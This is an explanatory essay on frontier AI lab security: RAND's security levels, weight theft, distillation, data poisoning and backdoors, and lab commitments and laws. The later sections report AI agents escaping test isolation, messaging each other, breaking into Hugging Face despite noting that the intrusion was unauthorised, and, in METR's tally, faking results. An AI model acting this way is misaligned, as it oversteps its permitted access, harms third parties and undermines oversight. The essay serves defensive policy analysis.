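# Is Stronger Information Security at Frontier AI Labs Robustly Beneficial?

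## What would stronger security protect, and what would make it robustly beneficial?

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company or project that trains the most capable general AI models. Criminals and foreign intelligence services want to steal some of the material these labs hold, competitors want to copy it, and regulators and independent testers need to see some of it to judge how dangerous the models are. Information security means keeping this material intact and away from people who have no right to it.

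Many people who disagree about the risks of AI agree that frontier labs should strengthen their information security. Whether they are right depends partly on what stronger security would protect, and partly on what makes a policy beneficial whichever side is correct about the risks.

### What a lab keeps in

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file of weights, a much smaller description of how they fit together (the architecture), and enough chips can run the model.

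*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on a model's weights because all the expensive data, methods and computing power go into producing them. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

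The thief also escapes supervision. Customers use a closed model through the company's own servers, where the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can run the model unobserved and retrain it to drop its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". The same is true of a stolen closed model, at least in the thief's hands, and the lab cannot get the weights back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a later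 one from the French company Mistral.

Distillation can reproduce much of what a model can do without access to its weights. The copier sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. RAND lists distillation among the ways of stealing a model, but guarding the data centre does nothing to stop it, because the copier uses the same access as customers. Distillation calls for different defences, such as limiting how many queries one account may send and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use.

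A lab also holds algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how for training better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights" and includes new model designs, training recipes, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it faster. These secrets are very valuable, since better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

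A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model immediately. Stolen training methods can improve every model the thief trains afterward, but only if he has the chips, data and engineers to use them. A criminal gang could do little with a training recipe except sell it, while a well-equipped rival company or state might value it more than any single model. Methods are also much harder to guard than weights, because they are in code, documents and researchers' heads, and some can leak in a short conversation.

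Safety information is different because overseers can use it only if it leaves the lab. It is what outsiders need to judge risk: what a model can do, how it did in tests, what has gone wrong with it, which safeguards the lab has in place and how well they work. Its value to an attacker varies. Precise instructions for defeating a safeguard would help a good deal, while the fact that a model failed a test would usually help very little. A policy of "keeping everything in" therefore treats information that overseers need the same way as material that almost no overseer needs to take away.

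### Security, secrecy and tampering

Security here means preventing theft and tampering, whereas secrecy means withholding information from outsiders, including overseers and the public. A lab can have either without the other. It could guard its weights closely and publish every test result, or it could tell the public nothing while leaving copies of its weights on employees' laptops.

Governments can be secretive about AI too. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and that the White House does not plan to publish the details. Under the framework, labs would submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. AI safety advocates objected to the secrecy. The columnist partly agreed, because nobody accepts secret safety tests for cars, but thought information relevant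 to offensive cyber operations was worth keeping private. Whether or not the decision is right, it does not make model weights harder to steal.

The separation is not perfectly clean, because some withholding is part of security. RAND's measures against state attackers reasonably include treating the details of the weight-protection system itself as sensitive. RAND also accepts that labs cannot responsibly share everything about the threats they plan for. But it warns against leaving the matter entirely to them, since one security team's idiosyncratic judgement could have consequences far outside the company. Whether to withhold a piece of information should depend on how much a thief would gain from it and how much an overseer would lose by not having it.

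Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, which theft violates; integrity, which tampering violates; and availability. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information from people who should not have it. Integrity means keeping data authentic and uncorrupted, which for an AI model means that nobody has secretly altered its behaviour. Availability means keeping the system working when its users need it.

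IAPS divides tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. The least sophisticated form of subversion gives a model a consistent political bias, which worries IAPS least because standard tests detect it fairly easily. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger phrase and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. A secret loyalty, which is more ambitious, is a hidden disposition, trained into the model, to advance the interests of a particular person or group across many situations without a trigger. IAPS judges that current models lack the abilities for sophisticated secret loyalties, though they may soon acquire them. Backdoors are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories, the Chinese company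 DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Stronger protection against break-ins would not have stopped him, because he did not need to break into anything, but checking the training data might have.

Integrity matters to the question of robustness because protecting it can stay valuable when protecting confidentiality does not. If a rival already has a model as good as the leader's, it gains little by stealing the leader's weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that the motive for sabotage would grow in that situation, because once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, two evenly matched rivals would each have strong reason to set the other back, and the victim might never recover the lost time. This argument is about incentives and no observed case supports it, but it gives someone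 who thinks theft is unimportant a separate reason to want stronger security.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of how much protection a lab needs uses the scale in RAND's 2024 report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including people from national security, the security industry and the frontier labs. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are everyday problems, such as an employee tricked into giving up a password or software that nobody has updated. Others involve espionage or force, such as bribery, components that a supplier has compromised, equipment that leaks readable signals, or an armed break-in. Many of these routes are independent of one another, so even excellent software security does not make up for an engineer who would take a bribe.

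The authors then described five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They worked with the experts to estimate how feasible each route would be for each class. A security level is the protection needed to stop the class of attacker with the same number.

| Level | Typical attacker | Rough size of one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, prompt software updates, standard commercial security products |
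| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but more access | Few people with access, restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
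| SL4 | State-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | A leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

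The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3. Each level is a goal, and the measures for it are only RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to meet it. Up to SL4, RAND defines a level as a system that can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but for SL5 it requires only that one could plausibly claim this.

The limit on outgoing data helps protect model weights because they are large, running to terabytes for a frontier model. If the file is two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, an intruder who has beaten every other defence still needs about 23 days to remove it, and the lab has that long to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a defence based on the same idea, intended to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The cap offers no protection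 against the theft of an algorithmic secret that fits in a few lines of code.

The definitions date from 2024 and remain in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced them in July 2026 and based a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets on them. Labs have adopted them more loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, and explains that this refers to the goals, not to RAND's list of concrete measures. Two labs could therefore both claim SL3 after taking rather different security measures.

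The meaning of the top level, SL5, has also shifted. RAND's 2024 report covered only theft and explicitly excluded integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that works with lab security staff, includes both and extends protection to research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models. It also treats a misaligned model that might copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, although it has no measures specific to that threat yet. Endorsing "SL5" today may therefore mean endorsing much more than RAND first described.

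### What "robustly beneficial" means

People judge lab security against very different pictures of the future. Four disagreements do most to change the verdict:

- **Alignment is hard or easy.** Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. If it is hard, even a well-meaning lab could lose control of its model, and outside scrutiny becomes more urgent. If it is easy, the main danger is what people choose to do with a model that obeys them.
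- **Advanced AI is near or far.** If it is a couple of years away, protections that take years to build may arrive too late unless work on them starts now. If it is decades away, today's weights will be obsolete long before the dangerous period.
- **The leading lab is trustworthy or it is not.** Security preserves whatever advantage the leader has, so it matters a great deal what the leader would do with it.
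- **Rival states are dangerous or can be partners.** 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* sets out the current form of this dispute: some people want to slow down until the systems are safe, and others reply that China would not slow down and that an authoritarian government might then get there first.

A measure m is robustly beneficial if it is good in expectation on each of these views. That is, V(m | w) is greater than zero for every view w on the list, where V(m | w) is the expected benefit of adopting m, compared with not adopting it, if w is correct. Being good on average is a weaker condition. It requires only that the sum of p(w) × V(m | w) be positive, where p(w) is the probability of view w, so a large gain on one view can offset a loss on another.

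Suppose a government orders the leading lab to move all its work to a sealed site and admit no outsiders. If the lab is trustworthy, the order is worth +10, because rivals steal nothing and the lab uses the time well. If the lab is not trustworthy, the order is worth −20, because nobody can see what it is doing with its advantage. An official who is 80% confident in the lab calculates 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 and approves. A colleague who is 50% confident gets −5 and objects. The order is worth approving only if the lab is more than two-thirds likely to be trustworthy. It is good on average by the official's estimate, but it isn't robustly beneficial, because she and her colleague still have to settle whether to trust the lab.

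Suppose the order also admits outside testers, and this version is worth +4 if the lab is trustworthy and +1 if it is not. It passes because its value is positive in both cases, and both officials can support it. But the first official now expects 3.4, slightly less than she expected from the sealed site. Someone confident in her own view may therefore expect less from a robust policy than from the alternative.

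A measure passes the test if we should expect it to do good on each view the test covers, even if it could turn out badly. The test can't cover every opinion that anyone holds, because then nothing would pass. Nobody has real numbers to put into it, so in practice people argue about whether V is positive or negative on each view, which is often difficult.

Fist, Khan and colleagues use similar criteria in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which discusses how the United States should prepare for the automation of AI research. They ask that a policy cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, that it not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries, and that it not create a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse to concentrate power. These conditions guard against misjudging the danger, the competition and the people in charge,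 respectively.

### SL3 and SL5 are different proposals

"Stronger security" can mean finishing SL3 or building SL5, and their requirements are very different. SL1 and SL2 are largely good professional practice, and RAND's experts mostly agreed on what they should contain. SL3 requires more, but RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns it into 262 specific controls that a lab could put in place step by step within six to twelve months. None of the views above gives an obvious reason to want crime syndicates or disgruntled employees to have the weights.

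From SL4 upwards, the measures change how a lab works. In its 2024 report, RAND expected them to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience. It called SL5 impossible at the time and added that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology could already support an SL5 site for running finished models, though limited connectivity and fixed software would make it unsuitable for most purposes. For labs that want to keep doing research at SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would also cut the protected network off from the outside world and confine each store of weights to a single building, which could rule out training one model across several sites. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's involvement.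 They aim for labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

Developers already weigh these downsides. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends only security level 2 for models that could give some help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, reasoning that society could partly adapt to a leak and that more protection would hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 4 for models that automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

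Vetting by the state, isolation from outsiders and slower research would each be an advantage on some of the views listed above and a harm on others. It is also uncertain how much the measures that bring these effects would improve security. RAND's experts disagreed most about the costliest measures at SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either group is right, the case for SL5 is much weaker than it looks.

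## How well are frontier labs protected today?

The most specific security promises that frontier labs have published cover roughly the attackers in SL3, meaning crime syndicates and some insiders. Labs are much further from SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Outsiders can't easily make a more precise assessment, because labs publish little about their defences and the few known thefts are a poor guide to how many have happened.

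### Known thefts and breaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted were different because people outside those companies had received copies of the weights legitimately, and someone passed them on. The report does list other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

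In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, which learned of the breach when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

The closest case to weight theft since December 2025 involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers but is not a frontier lab. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026, a well-known criminal group stole billing information and the digital keys that let people and programs into other systems. The intruders had used the company's own internal credentials and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup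 Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The second began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program.

The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data. It is unclear whose models these were and whether the intruders copied them. Fireworks specialises in open models, so some of the weights may already have been free to download, but a version that a customer had retrained on its own data would not have been.

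The breach also hurt companies that had trusted Fireworks with their data. Uber began notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal details such as addresses and licence numbers. An intruder obtained an access key that Cursor, a maker of coding software, had given Fireworks, and then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Frontier labs also rely on cloud providers and other suppliers, so an attacker may not need to defeat a lab's own defences.

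Other reports are weaker evidence of weight theft. Hackers claimed in June 2026 to have stolen AI models from the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, but this remains an allegation. In July 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of a large distillation campaign but said Moonshot had not hacked its systems, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

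OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that in 2026 their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into secured systems belonging to others. In September, senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about one such breach, at the model-sharing company Hugging Face (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Nobody stole a lab's weights in these incidents, but they show that labs sometimes fail to control what leaves their test environments. A lab needs the same kind of control to stop an intruder from sending weights out.

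### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and somebody discloses it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab that didn't detect the copying would find nothing missing. Even a lab that noticed might keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. The thief may also keep quiet, especially if it is an intelligence service that wants to use the model privately and keep its access to the lab's systems.

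The lack of reported thefts of frontier model weights is much stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states, because a state is more likely to keep a theft secret. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that such a theft would become public only one time in ten. After hearing of no theft, she should lower her estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or about 18%. Suppose she also starts at 20% for a criminal gang, but thinks its theft would become public nine times in ten, because the gang would probably demand a ransom or put the weights up for sale. That estimate should fall to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the lack of reports is weak evidence against theft by states, which SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

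Data on attempted thefts would be more informative than data on successful ones, since it would show who is trying and how far they get. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, requested such data at the end of September 2026, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), asking about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could erase the American lead in AI with a click if it stole an advanced model's weights. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

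### What the labs promise

Anthropic has made the most detailed promise. In the version of its policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded in 2025, it set a standard of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It expected to need protection against theft by states later, especially once its models could dramatically speed up AI research.

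Anthropic weakened this promise shortly before it put the standard into effect in May 2025, by excluding insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The exclusion also affects protection against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over such an employee's account can do whatever the employee can. Separately, the graders gave Anthropic 10% for setting measurable targets for containment, because it had offered only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to containment. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

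The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities and leaves a stricter "Critical" standard for later. OpenAI did not specify which attackers the High standard should stop, so outsiders cannot confidently place it on RAND's scale. It did promise to publish a summary of its security audit findings.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly and recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, but says its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

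Meta and xAI promised less in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition lets the company weigh security against revenue. xAI promised to stop motivated non-state attackers, which is close to the aim of SL3, but gave little detail on how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some other developers have made no public security commitments.

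Several of these promises also depend on what competitors do. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and proceed only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the risk publicly and press the American government to act. Such clauses have a reasonable rationale, since one lab's restraint achieves less if an equally capable model is poorly guarded elsewhere. However, labs cannot easily see one another's defences, so each may suspect the others of neglecting security, and a lab that wants to spend less on it can cite that suspicion as a reason.

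### A checklist for SL3 and a draft for SL5

Two documents from 2026 describe what the higher levels would require. The first is RAND's set of 262 controls for SL3, published in August. RAND adapted them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) general catalogue of security controls, and aimed them at 31 attack routes that organised criminals or insiders could feasibly use. Because each control is specific, an auditor could check a lab's claim to have reached SL3 one item at a time. None of the controls requires new technology, and RAND's timetable for SL3 is a year at most, which suggests that reaching it mainly takes money and attention.

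It is unclear how many of these controls the labs already have. In its work on protecting algorithmic secrets, RAND observed that the lower-level measures match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". In 2024 RAND had been more pessimistic about the trend, concluding that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take far more investment than labs seemed likely to make.

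The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also builds on NIST's catalogue. They started with what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late to get them. Under their plan, researchers work on an isolated network, which can link several sites. Inside it are small "weight enclaves", the only places where a protected model's weights may be used. The enclaves run only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside them. Research experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place on confined machines outside the enclaves.

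The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices, no windows except where safety codes require them, and shielding to stop equipment from leaking readable radio signals. Staff without the highest of five internal clearances need an escort at all times, and even those with it may not be there alone.

The security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft. This does not commit either company to adopting it, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. They also list the problems they have not solved, several of which affect the central defences:

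- **Chips.** An SL5 chip would have to keep weights secret even from the computer that contains it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on that computer's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attack. Nor do current chips prevent an attacker from stringing together many individually permitted operations to leak data. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs would have to persuade suppliers well in advance.
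- **Poisoned data.** A lab has to bring in outside data to train its models, and an attacker can hide harmful content in it. The draft requires labs to hold incoming data in a separate area until they have screened it, but its authors concede that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers.
- **Staff.** Besides the doubts about private vetting, privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a lab can monitor its employees, and there is no settled way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.
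- **Outgoing data.** The draft does not yet set the limit on how fast data may leave an enclave.
- **Certification.** A lab's own security chief or site manager would certify that its buildings comply. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with certification by the government.

These gaps would remain even if every lab agreed to pay for SL5 tomorrow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly ranks protecting weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes dedicated hardware to protect weights in uses where the secure areas inside today's processors are not strong enough.

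### What the law requires

Security was largely voluntary until recently, but several governments have begun to require it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies may sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code exempts a model from these requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one. Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared in 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

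California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by following a framework that commits it to very little. New York's RAISE Act broadly follows the California model and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

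Illinois appears to go further. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires developers to actually adopt safeguards against model weights being stolen, tampered with or accessed without authorisation. This duty also begins on 1 January 2027.

These laws will reveal some thefts to governments, but not necessarily to anyone else. Signatories of the European Code must report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within days of discovering them, but they need not tell the public. In California, a developer must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, California's law would probably not require the developer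 to report the theft, even if the developer knew about it.

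## Why do people with different views of AI risk support stronger security?

People who expect quite different disasters from AI often ask for the same protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that China will steal America's lead. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, fears that thieves will turn stolen models into weapons or handle them recklessly. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worries about models that a lab uses internally before the public knows they exist. Their reasons fit into one argument with four premises:

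1. Serious harm could follow if someone steals a frontier model or tampers with it, or if the lab fails to contain it.
2. At today's level of security, such failures are likely.
3. Stronger security would make them much less likely, at an affordable cost in money and research time.
4. Preventing them does good whether alignment is easy or hard, and whether or not the leading lab deserves trust.

Advocates conclude that stronger security is robustly beneficial.

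### What a thief could do

Ladish is mainly concerned with how thieves would use a model. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he described how his research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. A thief could do the same to a stolen model.

Theft would also undermine plans for handling models that might be misaligned. Most of these plans rely on a cautious developer who limits what the model may do and checks its work. Ladish expects thieves to be less cautious than the labs they steal from, because the people most willing to steal such a model are under pressure or care little about the consequences. A lab that can't prevent theft would therefore need a model that stays safe even when someone careless runs and retrains it, which is much harder to build than a model that is safe under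 the lab's own supervision.

This reasoning is weaker if the leading lab is racing as fast as it can. Theft would still add another developer who could make a fatal mistake, but the thief might not be much more reckless than the lab.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) is more concerned with national competition. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the stolen model to build better ones and quickly erase the American lead. Both countries would then be in a close race with little time for safety, so his argument also appeals to people who worry more about accidents than about China.

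Aschenbrenner accepted that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* explains that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the lab trained it. That limit matters less once the stolen model can work out better training methods itself, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. Writing code is not the same as directing research, but the scenario is less remote than it was in 2024.

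### Why tampering may be enough

An attacker who can't steal a lab's model weights may still be able to introduce something harmful, because even at SL5, a lab can't restrict incoming training data nearly as tightly as outgoing data.

Suppose a lab has a dangerous, misaligned model and uses a second AI to monitor it. An attacker could cause a disaster by corrupting the monitor, perhaps by planting a backdoor in its training data. Now suppose the model is well aligned. The lab has probably put fewer controls around it, so an attacker who undid its alignment would meet less resistance afterwards. In either case, an attacker could cause a catastrophe without stealing anything.

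How much ordinary security helps depends on where the attacker intervenes. Labs collect most of the data for a model's main training from the public internet, so anyone can try to poison it without breaking in. IAPS cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with model size.

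The data for later training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs access to the lab's systems to tamper with it. Banerjee, who co-wrote the IAPS report, thinks this kind of attack is more likely to succeed because an intruder can study the lab's filters and write data that passes them. Anthropic has shown that a backdoor can survive the safety training that follows. An attacker who reaches the servers that run the finished model could instead swap in different weights. Tight access controls would hinder both attacks, and the lab could detect a swap by regularly comparing the weights in use with a signed record of the originals.

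There is less evidence that tampering has caused serious harm. In one apparent accident, xAI trained Grok 4 on X posts that contained many of Pliny the Liberator's tricks for defeating safeguards, and users could then switch off the model's safeguards by typing an exclamation mark followed by his name. But Banerjee found no good evidence that the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that publish articles for AI companies' web crawlers to collect, had changed how models behave. He also points out that a backdoor triggered in many situations will probably show up in testing, while one triggered by a single obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects far fewer users.

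States also have less reason to sabotage models than to steal them, at least for now. IAPS thinks such sabotage is unlikely at current capability levels but expects it to become plausible once AI is central to weapons and their development.

### When a lab's own models break out

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before release comes too late. By then someone may already have stolen it, an employee may have misused it, or the model may have pursued goals that nobody gave it. A lab can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the lab keeps the weights.

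In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its models during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. It had tried to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. While searching for answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research network. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

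The failure was partly organisational. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had not applied its system for monitoring the models' reasoning to these tests. It now says the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This check favours the system, because OpenAI ran it after the breach and had already used the incident to improve its monitoring methods.

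OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better isolation might have contained the agents, and better training might have stopped them from trying to escape. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

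Some security measures against human attackers also help contain a misbehaving AI model. Isolated networks, narrow permissions and limits on which programs can read the weights obstruct such a model much as they obstruct a hacker. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) notes that some methods organisations use against disloyal staff also apply to "AI insiders". But background checks, guards and shielded walls do almost nothing to stop a model already running inside the building.

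A cap on outgoing data could stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside server. But breaking into another company may take only small messages, so a cap designed to block transfers of terabytes would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

Other measures contain models but do little against a human thief. For example, OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task proves impossible. It also now requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A lab could therefore meet RAND's original definition of SL5, which concerns only theft, and still have a serious containment problem. *AI Security Priorities* treats AI systems that attack their own infrastructure as a threat that needs its own analysis, and ranks that work fifth for cost-effectiveness.

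### Are these failures likely, and can labs prevent them?

Premise 2, that such failures are likely, is now hard to dispute for containment. For theft, the best evidence comes from what attackers have taken elsewhere. Ladish cites China's theft of 22 million US government security-clearance records and of designs for the F-35 fighter, which its hackers reached through less secure contractors. He also describes how Lapsus$, a loose group of mostly teenagers, tricked people into giving them access and stole files and employees' passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia. Aschenbrenner cites an indictment against a Google employee who allegedly copied AI code into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a private account.

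These cases show that capable attackers can steal closely guarded secrets, but they don't show that anyone has stolen a frontier lab's weights. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would leak the breakthroughs behind AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to the Chinese government. That period is over, and the public can't tell whether he was right.

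Premise 3 is that labs can do something about the theft of model weights. Some people doubt this because they think a determined state will always get in, or that keeping it out would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, calls this view reasonable but disagrees, and considers weights an especially good thing to protect. Ladish is also fairly optimistic, because security, unlike alignment, requires no new fundamental science. An unnamed expert cited by Aschenbrenner is more pessimistic, estimating that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would reduce the probability below 10%.

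Even partial security would reduce the number of thieves. A leading intelligence service that stole a model would have its own reasons to keep it from terrorists and criminals, but a model that any competent gang could steal would spread much further. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With 20 holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If security stopped the 17 weaker thieves, leaving only the lab and two leading states with the model, the chance would fall to about 14%.

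The result depends on each holder being likely to behave safely. If each had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of three holders would cause one would still be about 94%. Reducing the number of thieves therefore helps most against misuse, where a state may be much more restrained than a terrorist group. It helps less if alignment is so hard that almost anyone who runs the model will lose control of it.

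Ladish guessed that SL5, the top level, might take about a third of an AI company's budget. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown would still be worth it, because the United States would be better off keeping 90% of its research speed than going at full speed and having everything stolen. This comparison favours security because it assumes that theft would otherwise take the whole lead and that accepting the slowdown would prevent it. Modest measures can be worthwhile under less favourable assumptions, since finishing SL3 costs much less than SL5 and could keep out gangs like Lapsus$.

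### Which benefits survive a change of view?

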